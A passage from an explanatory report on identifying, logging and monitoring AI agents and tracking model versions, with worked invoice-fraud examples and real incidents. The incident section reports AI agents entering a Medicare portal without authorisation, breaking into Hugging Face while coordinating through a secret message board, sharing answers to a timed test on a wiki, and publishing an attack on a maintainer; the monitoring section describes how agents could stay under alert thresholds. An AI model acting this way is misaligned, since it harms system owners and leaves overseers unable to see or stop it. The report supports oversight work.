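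Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Copying makes the problem worse for systems that rely on reputation, because an operator can copy an agent's weights, instructions and memory to a new account in moments. The new agent can do everything the old one could, without the bad record. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that enforcing the uniqueness of an instance requires binding it to hardware.

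Suppose an agent can gain $500 by fraud before anyone reports it, and a new identity costs $0.88, Xu and colleagues' estimate for registering an agent on a blockchain. An operator who abandons each identity after one fraud makes $499.12 each time. With 100 copies working at once, the operator could make almost $50,000 before the first complaint arrives.

A service could charge for each identity. A fee of 88 cents is enough to stop a spammer who earns 10 cents per account, but only a fee above $500 would make this fraud unprofitable. At that price, the invented company would pay more than $3.65 billion a year if it registered every sub-agent, because it would need 7.3 million identities.

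A bond is fairer because an honest operator gets it back. The operator deposits an amount B and loses it if someone proves fraud. If the gain from fraud is g and the probability of proving it is p, the bond makes fraud unprofitable on average when

p × B > g

If a sub-agent could gain $500 from misconduct and the chance of proving it were one in four, the bond would have to exceed $2,000. But if the service held each bond for 30 days to allow for complaints, the company would have $1.2 billion tied up in deposits for its 20,000 daily sub-agents. A single bond for the whole company is more practical. It would have to reflect how much all the agents could take before anyone stopped them. With 20 sub-agents active at once, the bond would be just over $40,000. The money that Arbel and colleagues propose owners put into an A-corp could work in much the same way.

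Human binding links every agent's identity to a verified person or organisation. The service then applies its limits and bans to that owner, however many agents they run. On Moltbook, one ban would have removed 88 accounts on average. This is the delegation view's answer, and probably the most effective one, because people are much harder to copy than agents. But it is only as good as the verification. If owners can verify themselves with just an email address, one person can pose as many owners, and a determined fraudster can pay other people for the use of their names. Drake's hardware-backed registry would stop cheap mass registration, but perhaps not a fraudster who gains $500 from each device.

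Services can also give every new identity a low limit until it has built up a record. This restricts honest newcomers too, and a patient operator can build up records for hundreds of agents by having them trade small amounts with one another and report good results. The workload and instance views don't address the problem, since under them every copy that an operator starts is meant to receive a valid identity.

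### Agents that people run on their own machines

All these schemes depend on someone who issues the agent's identity or requires it to have one, but people can run agents without any such person or organization. OpenClaw, the software behind many of Moltbook's agents, is open source, so anyone can download it, remove any labelling code and run it on a home computer or a rented server.

The DFIR Report (2026), which publishes investigations of computer intrusions, described an intruder's server that held more than 13,000 files, including stolen credentials. The intruder had used OpenClaw and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to fix problems and organise the work in a large operation against many victims. Because the deployer was the criminal, he or she had no reason to give the agents honest IDs. An agent that sends its requests to a hosted model leaves a record with the model's provider,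 and an investigator might be able to trace the account. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, there may be no such record.

Employees' own agents are easier to deal with, even though they often run under the employee's account. The OpenID Foundation recommends that these agents identify themselves to company systems as workloads and receive short-lived tokens for specific tasks. The employer can enforce this because it controls the systems the agents connect to.

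A stranger's agent comes under the same kind of control only if it requests something from a service that requires identification. The bank can refuse any payment request that lacks a valid credential, because it already requires one from human customers. A supplier's public website doesn't require people to identify themselves, so its operator can't infer much from a missing label.

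## Whether identity records help to catch misbehaving agents

An agent can pass every credential check and still do harm, as sub-agent 7 did when it paid a genuine invoice into an attacker's account. The company then has to notice the problem, find the agent responsible and cut off its access. Identity records can help with all three steps if they distinguish one agent from another and someone checks them in time.

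### What a log entry should contain

Kasselman and colleagues treat logging as a security control as well as a way to keep a system running. They require durable, tamper-evident logs and list the minimum each deployment must record. The table compares that minimum with what the invented company would want to know about the original false payment.

| Field | Entry for the false payment | Part of the required minimum? |
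|---|---|---|
| Agent | finance/invoice-agent | Yes |
| Instance | copy-07 | Only if each copy has its own agent identifier |
| Parent | invoice-orchestrator | No |
| Acting for | Finance manager | Yes, if the agent acts for someone |
| Model version | Model B, November update | No |
| Tool or resource | Payment service | Yes |
| Action and decision | Pay $4,200 to a new supplier: allowed | Yes, though not necessarily the payee and amount |
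| Time and transaction | 10:42:16, transaction 90317 | Yes |
| Risk state | Normal at the last check | Yes, if it influenced the decision |
| Later changes to access | Credential cancelled at 11:20 after a complaint | Yes, with the cause |

The draft therefore doesn't require records to include the parent agent or the model version. An investigator could use the parent to get from one bad payment to the other 19 sub-agents, and the model version to tell whether the payment came before or after an update. A delegation token may identify the parent if the company's server includes earlier actors in it.

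The draft recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task, including the authority passed along and the intermediate calls. Following this advice would mean recording each agent's parent too. But a recommendation is easier to skip than a requirement, especially when the extra fields seem useless until something goes wrong.

The format of the entries is also left open, as noted in a proposal to the IETF for signed authorization records. One service might log the agent's full identifier and another only the name of its client program. An investigator would have to work out that both refer to the same agent, perhaps months later and with the help of someone at another company.

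Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) write in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit systems often capture isolated events and don't consistently show who delegated to whom or what the user intended. In the invoice example, the document store might have an entry for opening the invoice and the payment service might have one for paying it, with nothing to connect them. Neither entry would show that the finance manager had meant to pay only familiar suppliers.

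### Joining entries from several services

A shared transaction identifier can connect these entries. Suppose each service that worked on sub-agent 7's batch recorded the number 90317:

| Time | Service | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:41:03 | Authorization server | Issued a token to copy-07, started by the orchestrator |
| 10:41:20 | Document store | Gave copy-07 the false invoice |
| 10:41:34 | Model service | Ran the November update of model B and returned a request to pay |
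| 10:42:16 | Payment service | Paid $4,200 to a new supplier |

An investigator who starts with the payment can search for 90317 and find what the sub-agent read, which model processed it and who started it. Software engineers already follow requests through large systems in a similar way, called distributed tracing. Each task has one identifier, and each step records its own identifier and that of the step that caused it. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for such records. However, engineers mostly use traces to find errors and delays. Ordinary trace identifiers are unsigned, so an investigator can't fully rely on them.

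Without a common identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time. This works poorly for the invoice agents, because all 20 ran during the same 90 seconds. Even a small difference between two services' clocks could make the payment appear to come before the agent read the invoice.

Investigators can also use tokens to match log entries. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself. A thief who read the logs would find no working credential, but an investigator could still connect entries from two services that received the same token, because both would compute the same hash. The match fails if sub-agents share a token, or if an agent exchanges its token for a new one and nobody records the exchange.

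### Fifty agents and one key

Separate records can make misbehaviour easier to notice while it is happening, as well as helping an investigator afterwards. Suppose 50 agents share one key and each normally reads 10 files an hour. An attacker takes over one of them, and it starts to read 200 an hour.

| Record | Normal hour | Hour of the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | 500 files | 690 files | 38% more |
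| The hijacked agent's own record | 10 files | 200 files | 20 times as many |

A 38% rise is easy to notice if the total hardly changes from hour to hour, but office work is rarely that regular. If the total normally varies between 350 and 700 files, 690 is within the usual range. For a single agent, the same variation would be between 7 and 14 files, so 200 would still stand out.

The difference also affects where the company can set an alarm. If the alarm goes off at twice the normal reading rate, the threshold for the shared key is 1,000 files an hour. The hijacked agent could read 500 an hour indefinitely without triggering it, because the other 49 agents would bring the total only to 990. With separate records, the alarm would go off when the hijacked agent reached 20 files an hour.

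Even if the shared total did raise an alarm, the company could stop the hijacked agent only by cancelling the key for all 50. It may well hesitate to do that, and the hijacked agent would keep reading while it did.

Separate records produce more false alarms, because the company has 50 alarms instead of one. If each goes off by mistake in 1% of hours, the company will get an average of 12 false alarms a day, compared with about one every four days for a single alarm on the shared key. It could reduce the number by setting each alarm to go off at 50 files an hour instead of 20, which would still catch an agent that reads 200.

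A patient attacker might take over all 50 agents and have each read four extra files an hour. No single agent would read more than 14 files an hour, but together they would read 200 extra, as many as the single hijacked agent read in total. The company would therefore have to watch the combined figure as well as each agent's. Separate records allow both, because the company can add them up, but it can't work out each agent's share from a shared total.

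### A sub-agent with no history

The comparison with a normal hour requires a record of the agent's normal behaviour. Sub-agent 7 finishes before its record is long enough for this, so the company has to compare the sub-agent with something that lasts longer.

| Compared with | What the comparison could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier runs of the same template (the same instructions and tools) | One sub-agent that behaves differently from the rest | A mistake in the template, which every run repeats |
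| All agents of the same owner | Many small increases that add up | One bad payment among a thousand |
| All runs on the same model version | A change that began with an update | An attack on a single session |

Suppose each of the last 1,000 runs of the invoice template opened between three and eight documents. A sub-agent that opens 40 documents at a steady rate over 90 seconds would exceed that range after about 20 seconds. The company could notice this during the run even though the sub-agent itself had no history.

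To make the comparison, the company needs to record the template and its version in each entry, and the template needs to stay reasonably constant. If an orchestrating agent writes new instructions for every sub-agent, no two runs have quite the same template. The company could instead compare sub-agents that have the same tools and permissions, but these would be less alike, so it would have to tolerate more variation before raising an alarm.

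The original false payment would have been harder to catch. The sub-agent opened the usual number of documents and made a payment of ordinary size, so comparing counts would not have revealed anything odd. The new supplier was the only warning sign, and the company could have caught the payment only if the log included the payee and something checked that field. An attacker who knows what the company counts can usually keep the agent within the normal range.

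### From an alert to a blocked agent

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to monitor agents live, set alerts, log their actions and have a way to halt them. An alert has to reach every service that might still accept the agent. Kasselman and colleagues suggest the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard that lets services notify each other of security events. With it, the response to the hijacked file-reading agent could go like this:

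1. The document store notices that one agent has read far more than usual and raises an alert.
2. A person or an automatic rule decides that the risk is serious.
3. The company's identity system stops issuing tokens to the agent and sends a notice to the services that subscribe to its signals.
4. Each service discards the agent's stored tokens and ends its sessions, or reduces what it may do.
5. The services record what they changed and why.

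The notice is important because many tokens are self-contained. A service can check such a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is quick, but it doesn't show whether someone has cancelled the token. With an opaque token, whose contents the service can't read, the service queries the authorization server to check that the token is still active. This adds a request to each check unless the service stores earlier answers, which can be out of date.

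Kasselman and colleagues require services to enforce a cancellation "without undue delay" and to stop using old decisions once they receive the notice. They don't set a time limit in seconds, and services don't have to subscribe to notices.

A hypothetical example shows the harm a delay could do. An agent that reads 200 files an hour reaches the alarm level of 20 files after 6 minutes.

| Stage | A person decides | An automatic rule decides |
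|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches 20 files | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Someone reads the alert and decides | 30 minutes | None |
| The services receive the notice and act | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 37 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Files read by then | About 123 | About 23 |

If the document store didn't subscribe to notices, the agent could keep reading until its token expired. With a five-minute token, it could read at most about 17 files after the decision, because the identity system would not issue another token. In these figures, far more of the loss comes from waiting for a person than from the technical delay. In the Drift theft, Salesloft cancelled the tokens eight days after the intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's system.

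An automatic rule will sometimes stop an agent that is behaving properly. If the company's largest supplier sends 40 corrected invoices in one morning, the sub-agent that handles them will look just like one that is stealing documents. The draft allows milder responses than a complete block, such as reducing the agent's privileges or running a new policy check. The company could let the sub-agent keep reading but hold its payments until someone has checked them.

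Even seven minutes is too slow to stop a sub-agent that runs for 90 seconds, but the company can still stop activity that continues after the run. It could pause the orchestrator, search for other sub-agents that had read the same invoice, and recall any payment that the bank had not yet sent. All three steps require the parent and transaction fields from the log.

### How many organisations keep such records

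Industry surveys suggest that few organisations could use identity records to catch misbehaving agents today. About 22% treat agents as separate identities, 21% keep a live registry of their agents, and 28% can trace an agent's actions to a human in all their environments. Low figures like these help firms that sell identity products, since they give organisations a reason to buy. Respondents were also judging their own systems, and someone who has never had to trace an agent may not know whether it would work.

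The share of organisations that can identify an individual instance could be lower than 22%. An organisation can truthfully say that its agents have separate identities when its invoice agent and mail agent have different accounts, even if 20 sub-agents share the invoice agent's account. A registry updated hourly would also miss most agents that run for 90 seconds.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

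A breach in Australia shows how long an inquiry can take even when one party has detailed records. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government institute, it retrieved public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

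| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It evidently had records of this run, because its email said the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information.

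The portal had much less information for identifying its visitors. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its code directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no credentials. A log of guest visits can contain network addresses and times, but a guest login doesn't identify an agent or its operator.

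Signed requests, which Web Bot Auth provides, could have changed that. A valid OpenAI signature would have given staff at the agency someone to contact on 19 June, but only if they had noticed the agent's requests that day. The guest entrance would also have accepted unsigned requests. A signature would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the incident or the 29 days before it sent the email. To shorten those delays, OpenAI needed to search its records sooner and report what it found.

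Better identification inside the Australian government would not have saved much time either. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* reaches a similar view of where the delay occurred, calling the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It says developers have the best view of how their models behave, and recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. It also criticises the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks, as unsuited to this kind of incident.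 OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of its response.

The agent's actions were still in dispute in late September. Martin suggests that it may have just followed the site's directions, and that the files it wrote could have been chart images, which the portal created whenever a visitor requested a chart. That explanation fits less well with OpenAI's description of a test file that the model created and read back. The agent's activity log could probably settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released it when Martin wrote. Outsiders therefore had to choose between the accounts of two organisations that both had something to lose.

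### Finding an operator from the outside

In another case, the victim noticed the intrusion before the company running the agents did. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a cybersecurity benchmark, with some of their usual refusals reduced. Agents running on these models broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. CIR Magazine's *AI agent breach highlights cyber risk from advanced models* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and made it public before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI had not known what its agents were doing.

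Hugging Face could therefore contain the agent without OpenAI's help. This fits the file-reading example, in which unusual behaviour reveals the problem and a name is mainly useful for deciding whom to block and whom to call. OpenAI, by contrast, could connect the agents with its own test but wasn't watching closely enough to see that they had left it.

OpenAI's records did support a thorough inquiry afterwards. The company published a 37-page account on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published a 91-page analysis the same day. The analysis covers 7 to 13 July and describes how the agents worked together through a secret message board. An investigator with only Hugging Face's logs could hardly have reconstructed those exchanges. A record for each agent would not have been enough either, because the agents carried out the attack together and explaining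 it required the messages between them.

People outside OpenAI have also tried to identify its agents without such records. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, which researchers believed to be OpenAI's, had used a German wiki as a message board to exchange answers to a timed test. According to Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters, several investigators then searched for the same agents elsewhere. Some looked for identical text or similar usernames on other sites. Others looked for visitors with the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa. A few traced visits to network addresses at Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.

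Within hours of the first report, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had used these methods to find sites it had not mentioned and was sharing them. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a volunteer group he belongs to has traced likely activity to at least 14 websites.

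Martin reports that Transluce, a research lab, used public records of website scans to find agents that had probed three other sites in May and June, including the Australian institute that the Medicare agent had tried first. The agents used real attack techniques while looking for ordinary data, and Transluce linked them to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. OpenAI responded that much of this activity overlapped with cases in its own review, which it expected to take months.

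Such evidence can show that visits to several sites probably had a common source, but it is weaker proof of who that source was. Azure has many customers, and anyone who has read the wiki can copy an agent's username or favourite phrase. The investigators' counts of affected sites differed, and Reuters could not verify each claim. The investigators also could not reliably count the agents, since one agent may use several names and several agents may share one.

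A site owner can make this kind of matching more reliable by showing each visitor a different random string. If the string later appears on another site, the owner knows which visit it came from. The string still identifies a visit and not an operator, and the method works only if the agent repeats the string.

Sometimes only the operator's identity is unknown. In February 2026 an agent published a written attack on a software maintainer, someone who decides which changes to accept into a shared program, and nobody had identified the operator at the time. The text was public, so nobody needed a log to establish what the agent had done. The maintainer needed to know who could stop the agent and who was responsible for it. A delegation record would have shown this if the site that published the text had required one. Otherwise, the best evidence would have been with companies that had dealt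 with the operator, such as the website's host or the model's provider, and they would have needed a reason to release it.

| Incident | Who found the activity | How outsiders could identify the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, in a later review | OpenAI told the agency |
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed its role |
| German wiki and other sites | Reuters and independent researchers | Repeated text, usernames, questions and network addresses |
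| Attack on the maintainer | Visible to any reader | Operator unknown at the time |

Nobody traced an agent to its operator through a credential the agent presented in any of these incidents. This makes the case for identity records plausible, but it doesn't show how much time they would have saved, because nobody can rerun the Medicare breach with a signed request. The company in the invoice example could measure the benefit by planting the same false invoice in a series of test runs. It could give one group of investigators the shared-account log and another group separate entries with parents and transaction numbers, then compare how long each group took and how often it blamed the wrong agent.

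## Whether version records reveal faults in a model's performance

The log entry for the false payment names the November update of model B. An investigator who suspects the model would start by comparing the invoices this update processed with earlier invoices. The comparison works only if the name in the log always refers to the same thing. In practice, one name may cover several versions, or one version that runs in several ways.

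### Names that move

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can later point to a different snapshot. If a log contains only the alias, the entries from before and after the switch look the same.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces DeepSeek's model name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A customer who never changed their code would have used a series of different models in that time.

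A model name's appearance doesn't reveal whether the name always refers to the same model or can be moved to another. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the model behind each ID stays constant for as long as the ID exists, even though IDs have had no dates since the Claude 4.6 generation. This doesn't apply to the aliases of some earlier models, which Anthropic moved to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single undated name, `gpt-6-astra`, under "snapshots and aliases". For the previous generation, OpenAI's *Changelog* says that `gpt-5.6` points to `gpt-5.6-sol`.

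On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing its name. Because OpenAI announced the update, customers could divide their records at that date. It can be harder to find the date when an alias switched to a different snapshot. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a developer asked when "gpt-4o" had begun to point to a particular snapshot, and received a list of aliases and their snapshots without the dates of the switches.

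Customers can avoid such switches by pinning, which means requesting a snapshot by its fixed name. But providers eventually withdraw old snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave users of three image models six months' notice of their removal on 1 December 2026. Hosts may also retire the same model on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API 143 days before the retirement date listed by Amazon's Bedrock service.

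### What a full record would hold

Even a pinned name leaves out much that can affect an answer. A full record for one of the invoice agents' requests might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry | Who usually has the information |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | model-b-2026-11-12 | The customer, if it pins the version |
| Host | The developer's own API | The customer, unless a relay hides it |
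| Server pool and hardware | Pool 14, Google TPU | The host |
| Numerical precision | 8-bit | The host, which may publish it |
| Serving software and prompt template | Release 4.2, template c19e | The host |
| Hidden instructions and filters | Hash 7be0 | The provider |
| Settings, such as reasoning effort | Medium | The customer, if it doesn't rely on defaults |

Abraham and Bucknall checked how much of this information nine model developers and seven hosting companies disclosed. All nine developers used dated or otherwise versioned model names, and five documented how to pin one. Only two published a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. None of the nine stated in its responses which route a request had taken. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the precision at which it ran each model.

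The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and lets customers request old deployments by that hash. Of the 16 companies, it came closest to a full record, which shows that a commercial service can offer one. One person assigned the scores and a co-author audited the evidence, so a different scorer might change some borderline scores.

### A fault in one of twenty server pools

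The server pool is probably the field that customers miss most. Suppose model B normally misreads 2% of invoices and runs on 20 pools of servers that share the work equally. A bad setting in pool 14 raises the failure rate there to 22%. The overall rate becomes

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 22% = 3%

For a company that processes 1,000 invoices a day, the errors would look like this:

| Group | Invoices | Errors on a normal day | Errors during the fault |
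|---|---|---|---|
| All invoices | 1,000 | 20 | 30 |
| Pool 14 | 50 | 1 | 11 |
| Each of the other 19 pools | 50 | 1 | 1 |

A healthy model would make 30 or more errors on about one day in 50, so the total alone is weak evidence of a fault. But the chance that any healthy pool would make 11 errors in a day is less than one in ten million. If the company logged the pool number, it would find the fault on the first day. The model's name would not help, because it is the same in all 1,000 entries.

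Smaller differences between pools can mislead. If the company investigated every pool with four or more errors, chance alone would lead it to investigate at least one pool on about 30% of normal days.

The calculation also assumes that the company knows which 30 invoices the model misread. A pool number sorts failures into groups, but it can't show that an answer is wrong. To learn that, the company needs a person who checks the invoice, a supplier who complains or a test with a known answer. If it discovered only one error in ten, it would need about ten days to collect as many known errors from pool 14 as a complete check would find in one day.

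### Three bugs under unchanged model names

In August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

| Bug | Models and dates | Share of requests | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Worse answers |
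| Wrong configuration on some TPU servers | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | No figure given | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable next token | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; perhaps Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | No figure given | Errors that came and went, even with the same prompt |

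The first bug spread because of a routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers. It affected users unevenly because once a conversation had reached the wrong kind of server, its later messages were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people using the coding agent Claude Code had at least one misrouted message, while others noticed nothing.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups first. It says these missed the bugs partly because its evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovered from an isolated mistake, so a test could still end with the right answer. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random decline. When complaints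 rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

According to Anthropic, users' descriptions of specific changes, examples of odd behaviour and patterns across different uses helped to isolate the bugs. For the compiler fault, engineers also built a small test that reproduced it. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic was still adding to its list of affected models on 12 September, when it included Opus 3 under the second confirmed issue in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025).

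Each bug was tied to a particular kind of server or hardware, so a record of which server pool handled each request would probably have helped customers, whose logs showed the same model name for good and bad answers. Anthropic doesn't credit such a record with solving the problem, though. The host's name alone would have been a clue to the routing bug. On Bedrock, misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic.

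### Faults in the software around the model

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more problems, none of them in the model or in the servers that ran it.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
- On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
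- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Coding quality fell, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days later.

These changes also reached different users at different times, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems at first. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The new instruction showed no regressions in weeks of internal testing, but when a broader set of evaluations was run later, the score on one fell by 3%.

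The problems affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not calls to Anthropic's API. If the invented company had built its invoice agents with the toolkit, a log of the exact model version would have shown no change between February and April. The useful fields would have been the toolkit's version, the reasoning effort, a hash of the instructions and the time since the session was last active. With the first three, the company could have separated the problems fairly easily, because none of the changes was in force from 10 to 16 April.

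### One model at a dozen hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can run them, and customers often choose a host by price or speed. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, found that its Kimi K2 models behaved differently from host to host. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and measures two things. The first is how often the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service. The second is how many of its tool calls have the required format. A host can do well on one version of Kimi K2 and badly on another, as the format results from November 2025 show:

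| Host | Valid tool calls, K2 Thinking | Valid tool calls, K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Chutes | 83.1% | 96.7% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |

An invalid call usually fails where someone can see it, as when the payment service rejects a request with a missing amount. A valid call at the wrong moment is more dangerous. All of Groq's 1,042 calls with K2 0905 had the right format, but its score for calling tools in the same cases was 69.5%, below the 80% that Moonshot AI considers acceptable. An invoice agent with this problem might send a correctly formatted payment when it should have asked the manager.

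When Moonshot tested its own official service repeatedly, the agreement score averaged only 84% for K2 0905 and 76% for K2 Thinking, because the models' output is partly random. Moonshot also competes with these hosts for customers and sets the thresholds itself, although it has published half the test requests so others can repeat part of the check.

A model can perform differently on two hosts even when the weights are the same. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's work running K2 0905 on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The first attempt produced 218 successful tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The main cause was that the prompt lacked a marker, so the model continued the user's text instead of answering it. The software also turned some empty messages into stray text and discarded calls whose labels differed slightly from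 the expected format.

After repairs, mostly to the template that arranges the prompt, the number rose to 1,007. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents such calls with a component that restricts what the model can write, but vLLM had no such component. The weights were the same throughout, so a hash of them could not have distinguished the broken set-up from the repaired one, though a record of the template's version could have.

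In 2026 Moonshot AI replaced the checker with a broader one. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark results that users reported to wrong settings for randomness. The new checker first tests whether a host enforces the right settings, then tests image handling, long answers, tool calls and programming. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, so a host might run it after each software change but not every hour.

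### Whether GPT-4 got worse in 2023

The best-known study of change over time also shows how hard it is to tell whether a new version is worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 1,000 questions about whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. On 50 coding problems, the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

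Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* disagreed, distinguishing what a model can do from what it does in response to a particular prompt. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The critics added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", so they concluded that both were guessing. They also pointed out that the programming test did not check whether the code was correct, and that the June version lost marks for adding text around it.

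Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. The March version recognised about 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, while the June version recognised about 2% of the primes and nearly 100% of the composites. The March version did better on this set than the critics' results suggest, but the critics' set was harder because they had excluded numbers with small factors, which a model can often recognise as composite from the last digit.

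Both sides accept that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and such a change can be enough to break a program that depends on the model. If the invoice agents' software accepts only the word "pay", a model that starts adding a polite explanation may stop every payment. Other results improved, and GPT-4's score on questions that require several facts rose from 1% to 38%. James Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. The version name separated the two sets of answers, but which set looked better depended on the test.

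Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered as separate versions, but later writers sometimes cite the study as proof of silent change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), for instance, describes the fall from 52% to 10% as happening without any version change.

### Detecting changes from outside

A customer can look for unannounced changes by sending the same small request regularly and checking whether the replies shift. One method uses the probabilities that some services report for the most likely next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" every hour and record these values for the first token of the reply. The values vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare the averages of 24 requests with those of the previous 24.

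In tests on 290 altered copies of five small open models, this method gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The figure was 87.8% for a short algebra quiz and 67% for the MMD test described earlier. Hourly monitoring with this method would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the quiz and $146 for the MMD test.

The researchers then watched 189 real endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. All but three concerned open-weight models. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, so most of these detections remain unconfirmed. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the displayed tokens changed, which probably made little practical difference.

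Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do without them by looking for prompts where two possible first words are almost exactly tied. With the randomness setting at its lowest, tiny differences in computation decide which of the two appears. A small change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time.

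To find such prompts, the auditor sends many short ones three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The auditor then collects 50 answers to each of five prompts as a reference, and sends each prompt three times in every later check. If a tie is exact, three answers to one prompt agree with a chance of 1 in 4, and this happens for all five prompts with a chance of 1 in 1,024. A company that checked every hour and treated each such result as a change would get eight or nine false alarms a year, so it should wait for several suspicious checks in a row.

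In controlled tests, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days. They counted only shifts that lasted at least four days and found eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one, a switch from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The researchers found no suitable, cheap prompts for about a quarter of the endpoints they searched.

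Both methods give the company a date for a change, which it can use to divide its own error records if the provider gives no version. Neither can identify the cause of the change or show that answers have become worse. The methods are also poorly suited to a fault like the one in pool 14. If each of the 15 requests in a check had a 5% chance of reaching that pool, none of them would reach it in 46% of checks.

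### Tests with known answers

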